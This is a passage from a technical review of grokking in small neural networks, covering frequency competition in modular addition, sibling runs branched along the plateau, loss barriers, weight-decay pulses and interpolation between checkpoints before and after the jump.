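Random starting weights contain every frequency at some strength, and training keeps a few of them. Ding and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of ten starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the data split. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. Boosting one frequency well above the rest made it survive almost every time. But starting strength didn't fully determine the outcome, because some networks ended up using frequencies that Ding and colleagues had set almost to zero at the start.

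He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced how frequencies compete inside individual neurons. Their network had one hidden layer of 512 neurons and learned addition modulo 23, which has 11 distinct frequencies. Each neuron started as a mixture of all 11 and ended with one. Each frequency appears as one wave in the neuron's incoming weights and another in its outgoing weights, and it grows fastest when the outgoing wave's offset is twice the incoming one's. A frequency that starts strong and close to this alignment grows faster than the others, and its lead widens as it grows. He and colleagues prove that the best-placed frequency wins if the starting weights are small. When they held out a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, so that the network grokked, the frequencies competed similarly during memorisation. Weight decay then removed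 the losing frequencies, and test loss fell.

If this account is right, siblings should end up with the same frequency in the same neuron even when they branch early, as early commitment predicts. In a network this wide, the neurons together cover all 11 frequencies, so comparing the siblings' sets of frequencies would not test this. The experimenter would need to count the neurons whose main frequency is the same in both siblings. If frequencies are spread evenly, two unrelated networks would agree on about one neuron in 11.

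Siblings are most likely to learn different frequencies when two frequencies in a neuron are almost equally well placed, because a small difference in batch order could decide between them. In a network that keeps only four circles, a few such changes might replace one circle, leaving the siblings with three frequencies in common. Neither group branched its runs to test this, and the proof by He and colleagues covers only training without SGD noise.

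Shared frequencies also need a baseline, because the results of Ding and colleagues imply that runs with only their starting embedding in common tend to keep some of the same frequencies. An experiment should therefore compare siblings branched from the plateau with both siblings branched at step 0 and independent runs. If the siblings from step 0 share as many frequencies as those from the plateau, the starting weights had already determined which frequencies the runs would keep.

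### Moving activations between networks

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether separately trained networks learn the same internal representation. They ran test pairs through network A up to its hidden layer, then fed those activations to the output weights of network B. Both were feed-forward networks that had grokked addition modulo 97, where random guessing is right about 1% of the time.

| Source of the activations | Adjustment | Test accuracy |
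|---|---|---|
| Grokked network, different seed | None | 1.0% |
| Grokked network, different seed | Random rotation | 0.9% |
| Grokked network, different seed | Fitted rotation | 95.8% |
| Untrained network | Fitted rotation | 0.6% |
| Network trained on random labels | Fitted rotation | 0.7% |
| Network that grokked multiplication | Fitted rotation | 1.4% |
| Same run at step 10,000 | None | 36.2% |

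Mehendale and Chopra chose the rotation that brought A's activations closest to B's on A's training pairs. The method failed with untrained and random-label networks, which shows that fitting a rotation does not supply the answers by itself. The grokked networks had learned nearly the same representation in different coordinates.

Other measures suggested that these networks had little in common. Their lists of strongest frequencies overlapped about as much as random lists would, and the CKA between grokked networks was 0.096, lower than the 0.142 between untrained ones. The likely explanation is that each network used almost all the available frequencies, with 45 of 48 holding 99% of the strength, but emphasised different ones. CKA gives the most weight to the strongest signals, so it would mostly reflect that difference. The strongest frequencies therefore characterise these networks less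 well than they do the transformers in the same study, in which about four frequencies held 90% of the strength.

The network's own test accuracy at step 10,000 was only 37%, so the weaker result for that step still means that the final output weights could read its activations about as well as the output weights from that step could, with no rotation. Step 10,000 was about 2,600 steps before the average grokking time, so the coordinates were largely in place before the transition finished. The result is not evidence about the memorising phase, because the network had already begun to generalise.

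The same test would be informative for siblings. If one sibling's output weights work on the other's activations without adjustment, the neurons have kept the roles they had at the branch point. If they work only after a fitted rotation, the siblings probably learned the same representation after branching but arranged it differently.

The time since grokking also matters. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026) reports that transformers trained on modular addition form a compact core of activity when they grok, then spread the same computation over many redundant dimensions as regularisation continues. A sibling that grokked 5,000 steps earlier than another could therefore look more complex inside while computing the same thing.

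### What a barrier implies about the mechanism

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) call two networks mechanistically similar if the same kinds of change to the input leave their loss unaffected. Two image classifiers that both ignore the background but respond to an object's shape would be similar in this sense.

To test how this relates to barriers, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each CIFAR-10 picture, placed so that its position gave away the class. Classifiers trained on these pictures relied on the box, while classifiers trained without it ignored it. Curved paths of low loss joined the two kinds, but the straight line between them had a barrier, even after reordering neurons. They then fine-tuned the box-reliant classifiers on pictures without boxes. With a small learning rate, the fine-tuned classifier usually stayed linearly connected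 to the original and kept relying on the box. In one such test, with 2,500 box-free pictures, the fine-tuned classifier was still 90% accurate when they swapped the picture and kept the box, but only 17.5% accurate when they moved the box at random. A large learning rate produced both a barrier and a change in behaviour.

From this they conjecture that two networks without linear connectivity, after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, must use different mechanisms, and they show that this holds in a simplified one-hidden-layer model. Modular addition is a difficult case for the conjecture. Two grokked networks with different frequencies are both right on every possible pair, so no change to the input distinguishes them, and they are mechanistically similar by this definition. If a barrier remains between them after alignment, as seems likely, the conjecture holds only if "mechanism"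 includes the choice of frequencies. A barrier between siblings is therefore a good reason to compare their frequencies, but it does not show that they behave differently.

The reverse inference, from connected networks to a shared mechanism, is weaker, and Lubana and colleagues do not make it. Suppose every training example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both equal the correct answer. One linear model outputs x₁ and the other outputs x₂. Every model on the line between them outputs a weighted average of the two inputs, which is also correct, so the training loss is zero all along the line. But on an input unlike the training data, such as (3, 5), one model outputs 3 and the other outputs 5.

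Grokked networks could in principle do something similar. In a wide network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, sibling A could use half the neurons and leave the others at zero, while sibling B uses the other half for different frequencies. At the midpoint, each nonzero weight is half its value in the sibling that uses it, so each circuit's output is a quarter as strong, but both circuits still favour the correct answer. If the correct answer led by 20 in each sibling's raw scores, it would lead by 10 at the midpoint, and the loss with 113 answers would be only about 0.005. Trained networks rarely leave so many neurons unused, but siblings that differ in one or two frequencies could come close to this.

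Measuring the barrier on shifted inputs would not show that the two linear models differ either. If the correct answer for (3, 5) is 3, their squared errors are 0 and 4, and the midpoint's is 1, below their average of 2, so there is no barrier. Comparing the models' answers on the shifted input does. Modular addition has no shifted inputs, so only the frequencies distinguish the siblings. In this table, networks have the same mechanism if they use the same features of the input and, in modular addition, the same frequencies.

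| | Same mechanism | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Connected** | Siblings branched late in the plateau that keep the parent's frequencies and grok a few hundred steps apart | Siblings whose different frequencies occupy separate neurons, so both circuits still work at the midpoint |
| **Not connected** | Networks with the same frequencies whose neurons are in a different order | The fine-tuned BERT models of Juneja and colleagues, one relying on shared words and the other on syntax |

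## Branching along the grokking plateau

Lin and Wang ran the most direct test of when a grokking run's outcome becomes fixed. They copied each parent run at hundreds of points on the plateau, briefly changed the copies' weight decay, and trained them until they generalised. In their main task, copies disturbed early on the plateau could end up separated from the parent by a large loss barrier, while copies disturbed later ended in the same region as the parent. The shift happened about halfway between memorisation and the jump in test accuracy. The strength of this evidence for late commitment depends on what the copies differed in, which parents they came from, and which loss the barrier was measured on.

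### Three tasks and ten pulses

In the first task, parity matching, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and predicts whether they have the same parity. In the second, sparse parity, it receives 50 bits and predicts whether three particular bits contain an odd number of ones. It must learn which three bits matter. The third task is addition modulo 67. The networks for the first two tasks have four hidden layers of 128 neurons each. The network for the third has one hidden layer and starts by adding the vectors for the two numbers, so it treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 identically.

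Lin and Wang began branching when the parent first got every training example right. They made ten copies every 25 epochs and stopped 1,000 epochs before the parent reached 95% test accuracy. For 500 epochs, each copy's weight decay was higher or lower than the parent's by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25, and then it returned to the parent's value. The copies at one branch point started from the same full training state and differed only in weight decay.

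| Task | Training examples | Normal weight decay | Largest pulse as a share of it | Parent runs | Branch points | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity matching | 304 | 5.0 | 5% | 30 | 8,119 | 81,190 |
| Sparse parity | 550 | 1.5 | 17% | 24 | 8,975 | 89,750 |
| Addition modulo 67 | 570 | 2.0 | 12.5% | 16 | 6,832 | 68,320 |
| Total | | | | 70 | 23,926 | 239,260 |

For each branch, they recorded how much earlier or later than the parent it reached a given test accuracy. They also took the checkpoints where the parent and the branch each first reached 95% and measured the test-loss barrier between them, defined as the excess over the chord.

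Such small pulses would be hard to study by comparing independent runs. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted grokking times across 297 runs of small networks on modular arithmetic and found that they scale with weight decay to the power −0.64. By that fit, even a permanent 5% increase in weight decay would bring grokking forward by only about 3%. When Kataria reran ten configurations with five seeds each, the grokking time typically varied by about 8% between seeds. Copies of one parent do not vary in this way, so they can reveal much smaller effects.

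### When the response falls into order

Early on the plateau, a pulse that raised weight decay could delay generalisation or bring it forward, and larger pulses did not reliably have larger effects. Later on the plateau, branches consistently generalised earlier the more weight decay was raised, and later the more it was lowered. In all three tasks, this pattern appeared while the parent's test accuracy was still at chance.

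To put a number on the order, Lin and Wang take the five increases at one branch point and compute R², the squared correlation between pulse size and time shift. They do the same for the five decreases. With five points, R² averages 1/4 even if the shifts come in random order, so they rescale it:

corrected R² = (R² − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4).

If the five increases bring the jump forward by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs, R² and the corrected score are both 1. If the same shifts come in the order 20, 50, 10, 40, 30, R² is 0.01 and the corrected score is −0.32. Averaged over the 30 parity-matching parents, the score climbs gradually during the plateau and approaches 1 near its end. The change in each parent could still be sudden, because the parents may change at different phases.

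A simple model predicts that the number of epochs gained is proportional to the size of the weight-decay pulse. Suppose the network drifts along the floor of a loss valley towards the generalising solution at a speed proportional to its weight decay. Raising weight decay from 5.0 to 5.25 for 500 epochs moves it as far as 525 ordinary epochs would, so it arrives 25 epochs early. Raising it by only 0.05 for the same period gains 5 epochs, and the gain doesn't depend on when the pulse comes.

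The real shifts could be larger than this. Lin and Wang found that during the parity-matching plateau, the updates that reduce the loss roughly cancel the shrinkage from weight decay. If the drift depends on the small difference between the two, a slight change in weight decay can change the drift a lot.

In parity matching, the parents' overall weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation for most of the plateau, and changes in the norm were almost uncorrelated with changes in the order of the responses (median correlation −0.03). So the emergence of order was not caused by the weights shrinking to some critical size. In the other two tasks, the norm fell more clearly before the jump.

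### One parent run

The clearest timeline comes from one parity-matching parent run, which fitted its training set at epoch 375 and first reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,625. Lin and Wang branched it at 331 points from epoch 375 to epoch 8,625, which gave 3,310 branches.

Before about epoch 5,000, the response curves for the different pulse sizes crossed each other repeatedly. Between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, they separated into a lasting order, and the barriers fell rapidly at around the same time. This window is 52–57% of the way to the jump, or 50–55% counting from memorisation. Test accuracy was still at chance (50% in this task) and stayed low for about 4,000 more epochs.

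The usual internal signs of progress also appeared much later. Lin and Wang adapted the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues to this task by keeping only the part of the output that follows the odd-or-even rule. In four parents, the restricted test loss stayed near chance until about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss began to fall. The pattern for the full rule was almost absent from the last hidden layer until then.

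In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition experiments, the general mechanism builds up during the plateau, which matters for deciding when the transition happens. In parity matching, none of these measures shows the general rule until just before the jump, although the copies were reaching the parent's region thousands of epochs earlier. Another measure might still find an early trace of the rule, since each of these can detect it in only one form.

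### What the barriers add

The timing shifts show when a branch generalizes, and the barriers show whether it ends up in the same region as the parent. In parity matching, the barrier dropped towards zero at about the time the responses became ordered, although it stayed larger for stronger pulses. The point in training at which the outcome is settled therefore depends on the strength of the perturbation, as Kwok and colleagues found for image classifiers.

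Pulses applied after the barriers had vanished still shifted the time of the jump. Lin and Wang compare this to the biologist Conrad Waddington's description of a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys that grow deeper and narrower. An early push can send the ball into a different valley, but a later one only speeds it up or slows it down. They call the narrowing in grokking "canalization", Waddington's term for development becoming robust to disturbance.

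Sparse parity showed the same late fall in the barrier, but modular addition fit the pattern less neatly because its barriers were already low well before the responses became orderly. By the barrier measure, most of the 16 parents' plateaus came after the region was settled, much as early commitment predicts, but the run was still unpredictable at that point by the timing measure.

The two measures can disagree because two branches may sit at different places in the same wide low-loss region and reach the part that generalises at quite different times. Unordered variation in timing is therefore weak evidence that the outcome is still undecided, since it shows only that the arrival time depends sensitively on the path.

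In modular addition, branches with a low barrier between them could still use different mechanisms, since networks with different frequencies can be connected if their circuits occupy separate neurons. Lin and Wang measured only timing and barriers in this task. Comparing the frequencies of early and late branches would show whether the parent's frequencies were already fixed when the barriers were low.

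### Full-batch training and the missing noise

All three tasks used the whole training set at every step, so the siblings did not differ in SGD noise. The pattern in parity matching resembles the prediction for an outcome settled during the plateau, but that prediction was about continuing noise, not a pulse, and an outcome that survives one may not survive the other.

A pulse also changes the weights more than the size of the added weight decay suggests. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, an extra weight decay of 0.25 shrinks every weight by an additional 0.025% at each step. If gradient updates do not counteract this shrinkage, it reaches about 12% over 500 steps, and about 2.5% for the smallest pulse. In ResNet-20, Kwok and colleagues still found barriers halfway through training when they perturbed the weights by about 10% of their initial size. So the barriers after early pulses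 do not show that ordinary training noise would also have produced barriers.

Another useful control would be a pulse of size zero. The ten sizes do not include zero, and the comparison run is the parent itself. As described earlier, Ootani changed the outcome for a sixth of seeds just by changing the order of floating-point additions. A copy restored and trained without a pulse would show how much of the early disorder comes from numerical differences that training amplifies. The orderly responses later in the plateau are harder to attribute to rounding, because there is no reason to expect rounding errors to vary with the size of the pulse.

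### Which parents and which branches count

Only 105 of 1,000 parity-matching runs passed the screening, and the 30 parents are the first of these by seed. To qualify, a run had to take at least 5,000 epochs to go from 99% training accuracy to 60% test accuracy, climb from 55% to 75% test accuracy in under 1,000 epochs, and finish at 95% or above. Parents for sparse parity also had to improve without any reversal after passing 60% test accuracy.

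Choosing a parent run with a long plateau makes a clear two-stage pattern more likely. According to Lin and Wang, a long plateau in parity matching requires weight growth and shrinkage to stay balanced for thousands of epochs. Such a run may be unusually sensitive to a small change in weight decay. The 52–57% figure comes from one chosen run of this kind, and a parent that grokked at epoch 2,000 might settle at quite a different fraction of its plateau.

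The unscreened modular-addition runs best address this concern, and their results were the most consistent across seeds. But modular addition is also the task where barriers were low early, so these runs are better evidence that the timing is settled late than that the region is chosen late.

Branches that never reached 95% have no matched endpoint, so Lin and Wang compute no barrier for them and leave them grey on their maps. They also drop a branch point from the R² analysis in one direction if any of its five branches misses the 90% threshold. Failing to generalise where the parent succeeded is a large difference in outcome, so the barriers alone understate how much the outcome could still vary early in the plateau. Some parity-matching parents have many such branches. However, some of these branches may only have been slow, and would have generalised after the limit of 40,000 epochs.

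### Test loss, training loss and the ℓ1 experiment

Lin and Wang measured only test-loss barriers in the three main tasks. This matters because in their follow-up on addition modulo 97, which replaced weight decay with an ℓ1 penalty, the test-loss barrier stayed near zero for most of the scan while the training-loss barrier collapsed late (see the section on measuring barriers). In the follow-up, they trained on 40% of the pairs and raised or lowered the penalty's strength by 15% to 75% for 500 updates. Even well before the jump, increases brought generalisation forward and decreases delayed it, but the shifts lined up with the size of the change only close to the jump.

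The choice of endpoint may explain the difference. A network that has just reached 95% test accuracy still makes errors, some perhaps confidently, so its test loss is not yet near zero. Mixing two such networks can make their wrong answers less confident while damaging some correct ones, and the two effects on test loss can cancel. Training loss is already near zero at both endpoints, so damage from mixing shows up directly as higher training loss.

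The same thing could have happened in the main modular-addition task. Its test barriers were low early on, but a training barrier may have persisted for longer, in which case its region was determined later than the maps suggest. Computing training-loss barriers for the same pairs of checkpoints would resolve this without further training.

The ℓ1 runs are also the only ones that Lin and Wang trained on minibatches, with 2,048 pairs at a time. The table of sums modulo 97 has 9,409 entries, so the training set holds about 3,760 pairs and each epoch has two batches. The siblings did not differ in batch order here either, because each branch restored the parent's position in the data and its random-number state. The experiment therefore shows how a run with SGD noise responds to a pulse, but not how it responds to different noise.

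### Less time to diverge

A late branch has fewer epochs to move away from its parent. In the example run, a copy made at epoch 375 had about 9,250 epochs before the parent's jump, while one made at epoch 8,625 had 1,000, and the pulse took up half of those. Barriers would therefore shrink along the plateau even if the landscape never narrowed.

Lin and Wang offer evidence against this explanation. They define the onset of order strictly, as the first branch point at which both increases and decreases give a consistent order at four accuracy thresholds from 60% to 95%. In three parity-matching parents, they compared pulses that started at the onset with pulses that started 500 epochs earlier. Every 50 epochs, up to epoch 10,000, they recorded the direction in which each network's weights were moving. They then projected these directions onto the two axes along which they varied most. The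 branches from the earlier pulses clearly left the parent's path, while those from the onset pulses largely overlapped with it for several thousand epochs.

The two groups had nearly the same time to diverge. If the onset was at epoch 5,250 and the jump at 9,625, the later group had 4,375 epochs left and the earlier one 4,875. This difference of about a tenth is too small to explain a sharp contrast. The barrier also drops rapidly near the onset, whereas a shortage of time alone should make it fall gradually.

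Still, the comparison covers three parents and uses directions of movement in two dimensions, so it does not test the barriers themselves. Lin and Wang also chose the onset as the first point where the branches behave in an orderly way, which makes the branches' orderly paths less surprising. The argument applies only to the drop near the onset. The shorter time could explain much of the remaining decline towards the end of the plateau.

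A more direct control would compare each branch with the parent at a fixed interval after the branch point, say 3,000 epochs. Because the training loss is near zero throughout the plateau, an experimenter could measure the training-loss barrier between them without waiting for either to generalise.

### Changes that last and changes that fade

Other studies intervene on the plateau but measure only the timing of the jump. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, again with full batches. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and data, and followed the same path until a chosen step after memorisation. From then on, the researchers rescaled the weights after every update to hold the total norm at a fixed multiple of its usual value at grokking.

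With the norm held at 0.85 times that value, the median run grokked at step 1,492. The median was 4,077 steps at 1.00 times, 13,426 at 1.15 and 27,925 at 1.30. Between 0.85 and 1.15, the delay grew exponentially, roughly tripling with each increase of 0.15. But when the weights were rescaled only once and the run then continued freely, the median grokking time stayed within about 15% of that of unmodified runs, even for rescalings of 30% up or down. The optimizer soon brought the norm back to its usual path.

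This result is compatible with Lin and Wang's finding that temporary pulses had effects that lasted until the jump. A median within 15% leaves room for small, ordered shifts that can be detected by comparing each branch with its own parent. In the same study, at the standard learning rate, none of the 16 runs held at 1.30 times the usual norm had grokked by step 20,000, but at least 12 had by step 30,000. A researcher who stopped at step 20,000 would have concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

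Some of the same researchers intervened at the moment of memorisation in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026). From that step onwards, they either froze the norm or removed weight decay. None of the six altered runs grokked, while all three unaltered runs did. Memorising the training set therefore did not commit these networks to generalising regardless of later changes to training, which fits earlier findings that grokking in this setting needs regularisation. However, the early-commitment hypothesis is about noise in an otherwise fixed training recipe, and it does not predict that networks will still grok after a permanent change to that recipe. The runs with a frozen norm might also have grokked eventually, since the delay grows steeply with the norm.

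*Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026) adjusts weight decay after memorisation in response to a signal from the network's attention. Over ten seeds, mean grokking time fell from epoch 4,313 to epoch 4,056, about 6%. A paired t-test gave p = 0.060, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The signal always peaked before grokking, but the two times were almost unrelated.

Such an intervention is also easy to overinterpret. The first version of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) claimed that a particular kind of synchronisation inside the network was a cause of grokking, based on a change of weight decay made after the synchronisation had appeared. The revised version withdraws the claim because the experiment never altered the synchronisation itself. Lin and Wang's pulses likewise show that the run responds differently at different times, but cannot identify which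 internal change is responsible.

### A window that decides the outcome

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, found that the timing of weight decay determines what kind of solution a network learns. Ali trained small transformers to apply two reorderings of a set of symbols, one after the other. The test uses pairs of reorderings that never occurred together in training, so memorising the training pairs does not help. Each run started from the beginning instead of from a saved checkpoint and trained with minibatches for 20,000 steps, with weight decay applied only during one 5,000-step window.

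| Weight decay applied during | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| No steps | 15% |
| Steps 0–5,000 | 15% |
| Steps 5,000–10,000 | 93% |
| Steps 15,000–20,000 | 74% |
| All steps, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

The outcome seems to stay open for most of training, since even weight decay in the last quarter rescued many networks from memorising. In Ali's closer scan, moving the start of the weight-decay window from step 0 to step 400 raised accuracy from 15% to 93%. Ali concludes that weight decay does nothing in the earliest stage of training.

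That scan supports a narrower conclusion. Applying weight decay only from step 400 to step 5,400 works, even though that window lies almost entirely inside the first quarter of training. The window from step 0 to step 5,000 fails. Because the scan moves a window of fixed width, it can't separate the effect of omitting the first 400 steps from the effect of adding 400 at the end. Early weight decay may do harm, or the network may need some after step 5,000.

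Ali found no such window for grokking on modular arithmetic, where well-tuned constant weight decay reached generalisation about five times sooner than weight decay applied only during a window. The timing of weight decay can determine the outcome when a network can settle permanently on either memorising or composing. In modular arithmetic with adequate weight decay, memorisation is temporary and the timing mostly affects how long generalisation is delayed.

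### Branching after the jump

All the hypotheses in the predictions table imply that siblings that branch after the jump stay connected. Janati and colleagues show that such siblings can still behave very differently if they differ in something other than noise. They copied five Muon runs at step 6,000, after the runs had grokked, and changed only how the loss was calculated, to avoid losing numerical precision. By step 100,000, training and test accuracy had collapsed together in all five originals but in none of the corrected copies. The five continuations with a lower learning rate, mentioned earlier, started from the same saved states and also collapsed.

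Their networks could also drift apart internally without losing accuracy. In longer continuations from a shared state, the output weights of two branches started identical but became nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity −0.03). Each branch could decode its own internal representation but not the other's. Janati and colleagues did not measure barriers, and the branches differed in which parameters were trainable, so this result does not count against the prediction for noise. It does show that, at least with Muon, a network can keep changing internally after it reaches 95% test accuracy.

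### Varying the noise itself

Studies so far have either not varied the batch order or changed something else along with it. *The Order Is The Message* varies data order from the first epoch, so its runs share no part of the plateau. The closest work on the effect of noise during a plateau is *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026), which presents a theoretical model and a small experiment. The experiment used a linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. Ersoy and Wiesner trapped the network in a state that used only one feature and continued training from that checkpoint. It stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the second feature, whereas a network with random starting weights learned both in about ten epochs.

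In their account, SGD noise eventually kicks the network over a ridge in the loss, as heat lets a molecule escape from a bound state. The average waiting time τ should then follow

ln τ = ln τ₀ + ΔE / T,

where ΔE is the height of the effective barrier and T, the strength of the noise, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. They varied the learning rate tenfold at a fixed batch size, and the logarithm of the waiting time followed the predicted straight line closely (R² = 0.991).

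An escape of this kind is memoryless, so a network that has spent 4,000 epochs on the plateau is no closer to leaving than one that has spent 100. The time left on the plateau then has a standard deviation equal to its mean. If siblings branched at mid-plateau had an average of 5,000 epochs left, their grokking times would typically differ by thousands of epochs, and branching later would not reduce the spread. If weight decay instead steadily removes memorised answers, their grokking times would differ much less, and the spread would shrink the later they branched.

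The final region could be the same in both cases. Ersoy and Wiesner's network has one best solution to escape to, so its outcome is fixed while the time of the jump is almost entirely random. Their mechanism cannot explain all grokking, because Lin and Wang's three tasks grok with full batches and no SGD noise. Ersoy and Wiesner's linear network also cannot memorise, so its plateau has a different cause from the one in modular arithmetic.

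The reliability check in Truong's *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* came closest to the missing experiment. Its three control branches from each checkpoint differed only in their batch sequences, so they were sibling runs in the original sense. Truong compared their test losses but did not interpolate between the runs. Training such branches until they grok and measuring both barriers between them would directly test early commitment on the plateau, and would need only a few hundred runs.

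## Interpolating between checkpoints before and after grokking

Sibling runs test whether the outcome of grokking was still open when the experimenter copied the parent, but they reveal little about the loss landscape between the memorising network and the generalising one. To study that, the experimenter can take two checkpoints from a single run, one on the plateau and one after the jump in test accuracy, and measure training and test loss along the straight line between their weights. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, used such lines mainly between the start and end of training, but they note that the technique works for any two training steps.

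Researchers disagree about whether a network must pass through a region of high training loss to leave its memorised solution, or can move away from it gradually while training loss stays low. Interpolation can settle part of this disagreement.

### Reading the two curves

The training loss is close to zero at both ends of the line, so any rise between them is easy to see. The test loss starts high and ends low, so its whole curve is more useful than a single barrier number (see the section on measuring barriers).

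| Training loss on the line | Test loss on the line | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stays low | Falls steadily | There is no ridge on this line, so a slow drift is possible |
| Stays low | Stays high, then drops near the grokked end | There is no ridge, but only mixtures close to the grokked network generalise |
| Stays low | Rises above its starting value, then falls | The rise cannot have held the run back, because training does not use the test loss |
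| Rises, then falls | Any shape | There is a ridge on this line, but the run may have gone around it |

A training loss that looks flat may still have a slope. In the standard grokking run of Tian and colleagues, training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 1,000, and the training loss then fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 by the time validation accuracy approached 99%, a drop that is visible only on a logarithmic axis. *Omnigrok* (2022) describes networks by the overall size of their weights and the state of their internal representation. The test loss depends strongly on the representation, and the training loss depends on it only weakly, but enough to move the network to the generalising solution.

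### A ridge that the run never climbed

Training follows a curved path, so the straight line between two checkpoints can easily cross a region of higher loss that the run avoided.

Suppose a network adds modulo 113 with two circuits, one for memorised answers and one for the general rule. Each circuit's signal passes through two layers of weights, so let its strength be the square of a single number, u for the memorising circuit and v for the general one. On a training pair, both circuits favour the right answer, and its score leads each of the 112 wrong answers by u² + v². The loss is then

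ln(1 + 112 · e^−(u² + v²)).

Before grokking, u = 3 and v = 0. Afterwards, u = 0 and v = 3. In both cases, the lead is 9 and the loss is about 0.014. Halfway along the straight line between these points, u and v are both 1.5, the lead is 4.5, and the loss is 0.81. But a run could instead move along the quarter circle u² + v² = 9, gradually exchanging one circuit for the other without changing its training loss.

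Suppose that on held-out pairs the memorising circuit favours a wrong answer by u². The network gets these pairs right once v exceeds u, halfway along the arc. Test accuracy jumps at that point, although the weights move smoothly and the training loss is constant.

An experimenter can test the path that training took by saving perhaps 50 checkpoints between memorisation and the end of the transition and interpolating between each one and the next. These 49 short lines follow the path much more closely than one long line does. The training loss log gives much of the same information, because a run whose training loss stays low throughout the plateau has followed a low-loss path from memorising to generalising. Interpolating also checks what happened between logged steps.

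Vlaar and Frankle also found that the shape of the loss along the straight line from initial to final weights did not reliably predict test accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the initial weights, data, optimizer or architecture. Pretraining on another image dataset removed the ridge and improved accuracy, but a smaller training set could also remove the ridge while making accuracy worse. The distance between the endpoints did not reliably predict a ridge either.

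Vlaar and Frankle found that changing weight decay alone changed the shape of the loss along their interpolation lines. Grokking experiments often vary weight decay to speed up or slow down the transition, so a difference in this shape between two such runs doesn't necessarily mean that one network had a harder obstacle to cross. In another experiment, Vlaar and Frankle trained networks starting from the top of a ridge in the loss. These networks learned faster and became more accurate than networks trained from the original random weights, and no ridge remained between their new starting points and their final weights. A point with high loss on the line is therefore not necessarily a bad place to start training.

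### Three phases under a flat loss

Nanda and colleagues found gradual change inside a network while its training and test losses stayed flat. They divided their main run, on addition modulo 113, into three phases using two other measures of loss. They calculated the restricted loss with only the finished network's five frequencies, and the excluded loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

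| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The excluded loss, the most informative of these measures, shows that at epoch 1,400 the network could answer the training pairs without the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs it increasingly depended on them, even for answers it had already memorised. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both.

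One interpretation is that the network contains both algorithms in the same weights almost from the start, and that grokking is a change in how much each contributes to its answers rather than a jump from one basin to another. On this view, test accuracy rises late because the general algorithm must be both accurate and strong enough to outweigh the memorised answers. The three phases support this for modular addition, and Nanda and colleagues also saw them in other small networks. But the measures use five frequencies taken from the finished network, so they could not detect a different general solution that formed and then disappeared.

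Theory supports the idea of a drift without a ridge. Let L be the training loss, ‖w‖² the sum of squared weights and λ the strength of weight decay. If training uses the whole dataset and takes infinitely small steps, it never increases L + λ‖w‖². A run that starts from weights w₀ with zero training loss must therefore satisfy, at every later time,

L ≤ λ(‖w₀‖² − ‖w‖²).

If the weight decay coefficient λ is 0.0001 and the sum of squared weights falls from 1,000 to 600, the training loss can never exceed 0.04 during the run. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) uses this argument to prove that with weak enough weight decay, the run stays arbitrarily close to the set of weights with zero training loss. In an example in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), a small two-layer network had almost no training loss after 100 steps, but its test loss fell only much later, as the weights slowly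 shrank. The guarantee does not exactly cover the usual experiments, which use AdamW, because AdamW takes sizeable steps and applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

### The nearest published experiment

No published study appears to have tested these accounts by measuring both losses along the exact straight line between a plateau checkpoint and a grokked one. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97, saved the weights throughout training, and plotted loss and accuracy along the direction from each checkpoint to the grokked weights.

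The plots show two minima of the training loss, only one of which also has a low validation loss. Notsawo and colleagues conclude that the network is in a local minimum while it memorises and groks when it escapes it. They describe a "perturbed valley of bad solutions" between the two stages.

Their method weakens this conclusion. Before plotting, they rescaled the direction so that each neuron's part of it was as large as that neuron's own weights. If two neurons have weights of equal size but must move by 0.1 and 1 to reach the grokked network, rescaling makes both move by the same amount, so the line misses the grokked network. The captions to some of their additional plots give only the plain difference between the two sets of weights, so those lines may reach it. Notsawo and colleagues also warn that a one-dimensional view of such a large space must be interpreted carefully.

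Even an exact ridge would not show that the run climbed it, and other measurements by Notsawo and colleagues suggest that for most of the plateau it did not. A run that crosses the top of a ridge normally passes through a point where the loss curves downwards in its direction of travel. They found no significant downward curvature along the run except during slingshots, which are brief spikes in the training loss that recur throughout training. When they reduced the spikes by limiting the size of the gradient, the networks generalised later but still generalised. The spikes may speed up grokking, but large ones do not seem to be necessary.

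Notsawo and colleagues also found that more than 98% of the variation in the weights during training lay in two directions. A future study could therefore map the training loss over the plane through a memorising checkpoint, a mid-plateau checkpoint and a grokked one. The map would show both the straight line from the memorising checkpoint to the grokked one and much of the path taken in training.

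### Basins of different complexity

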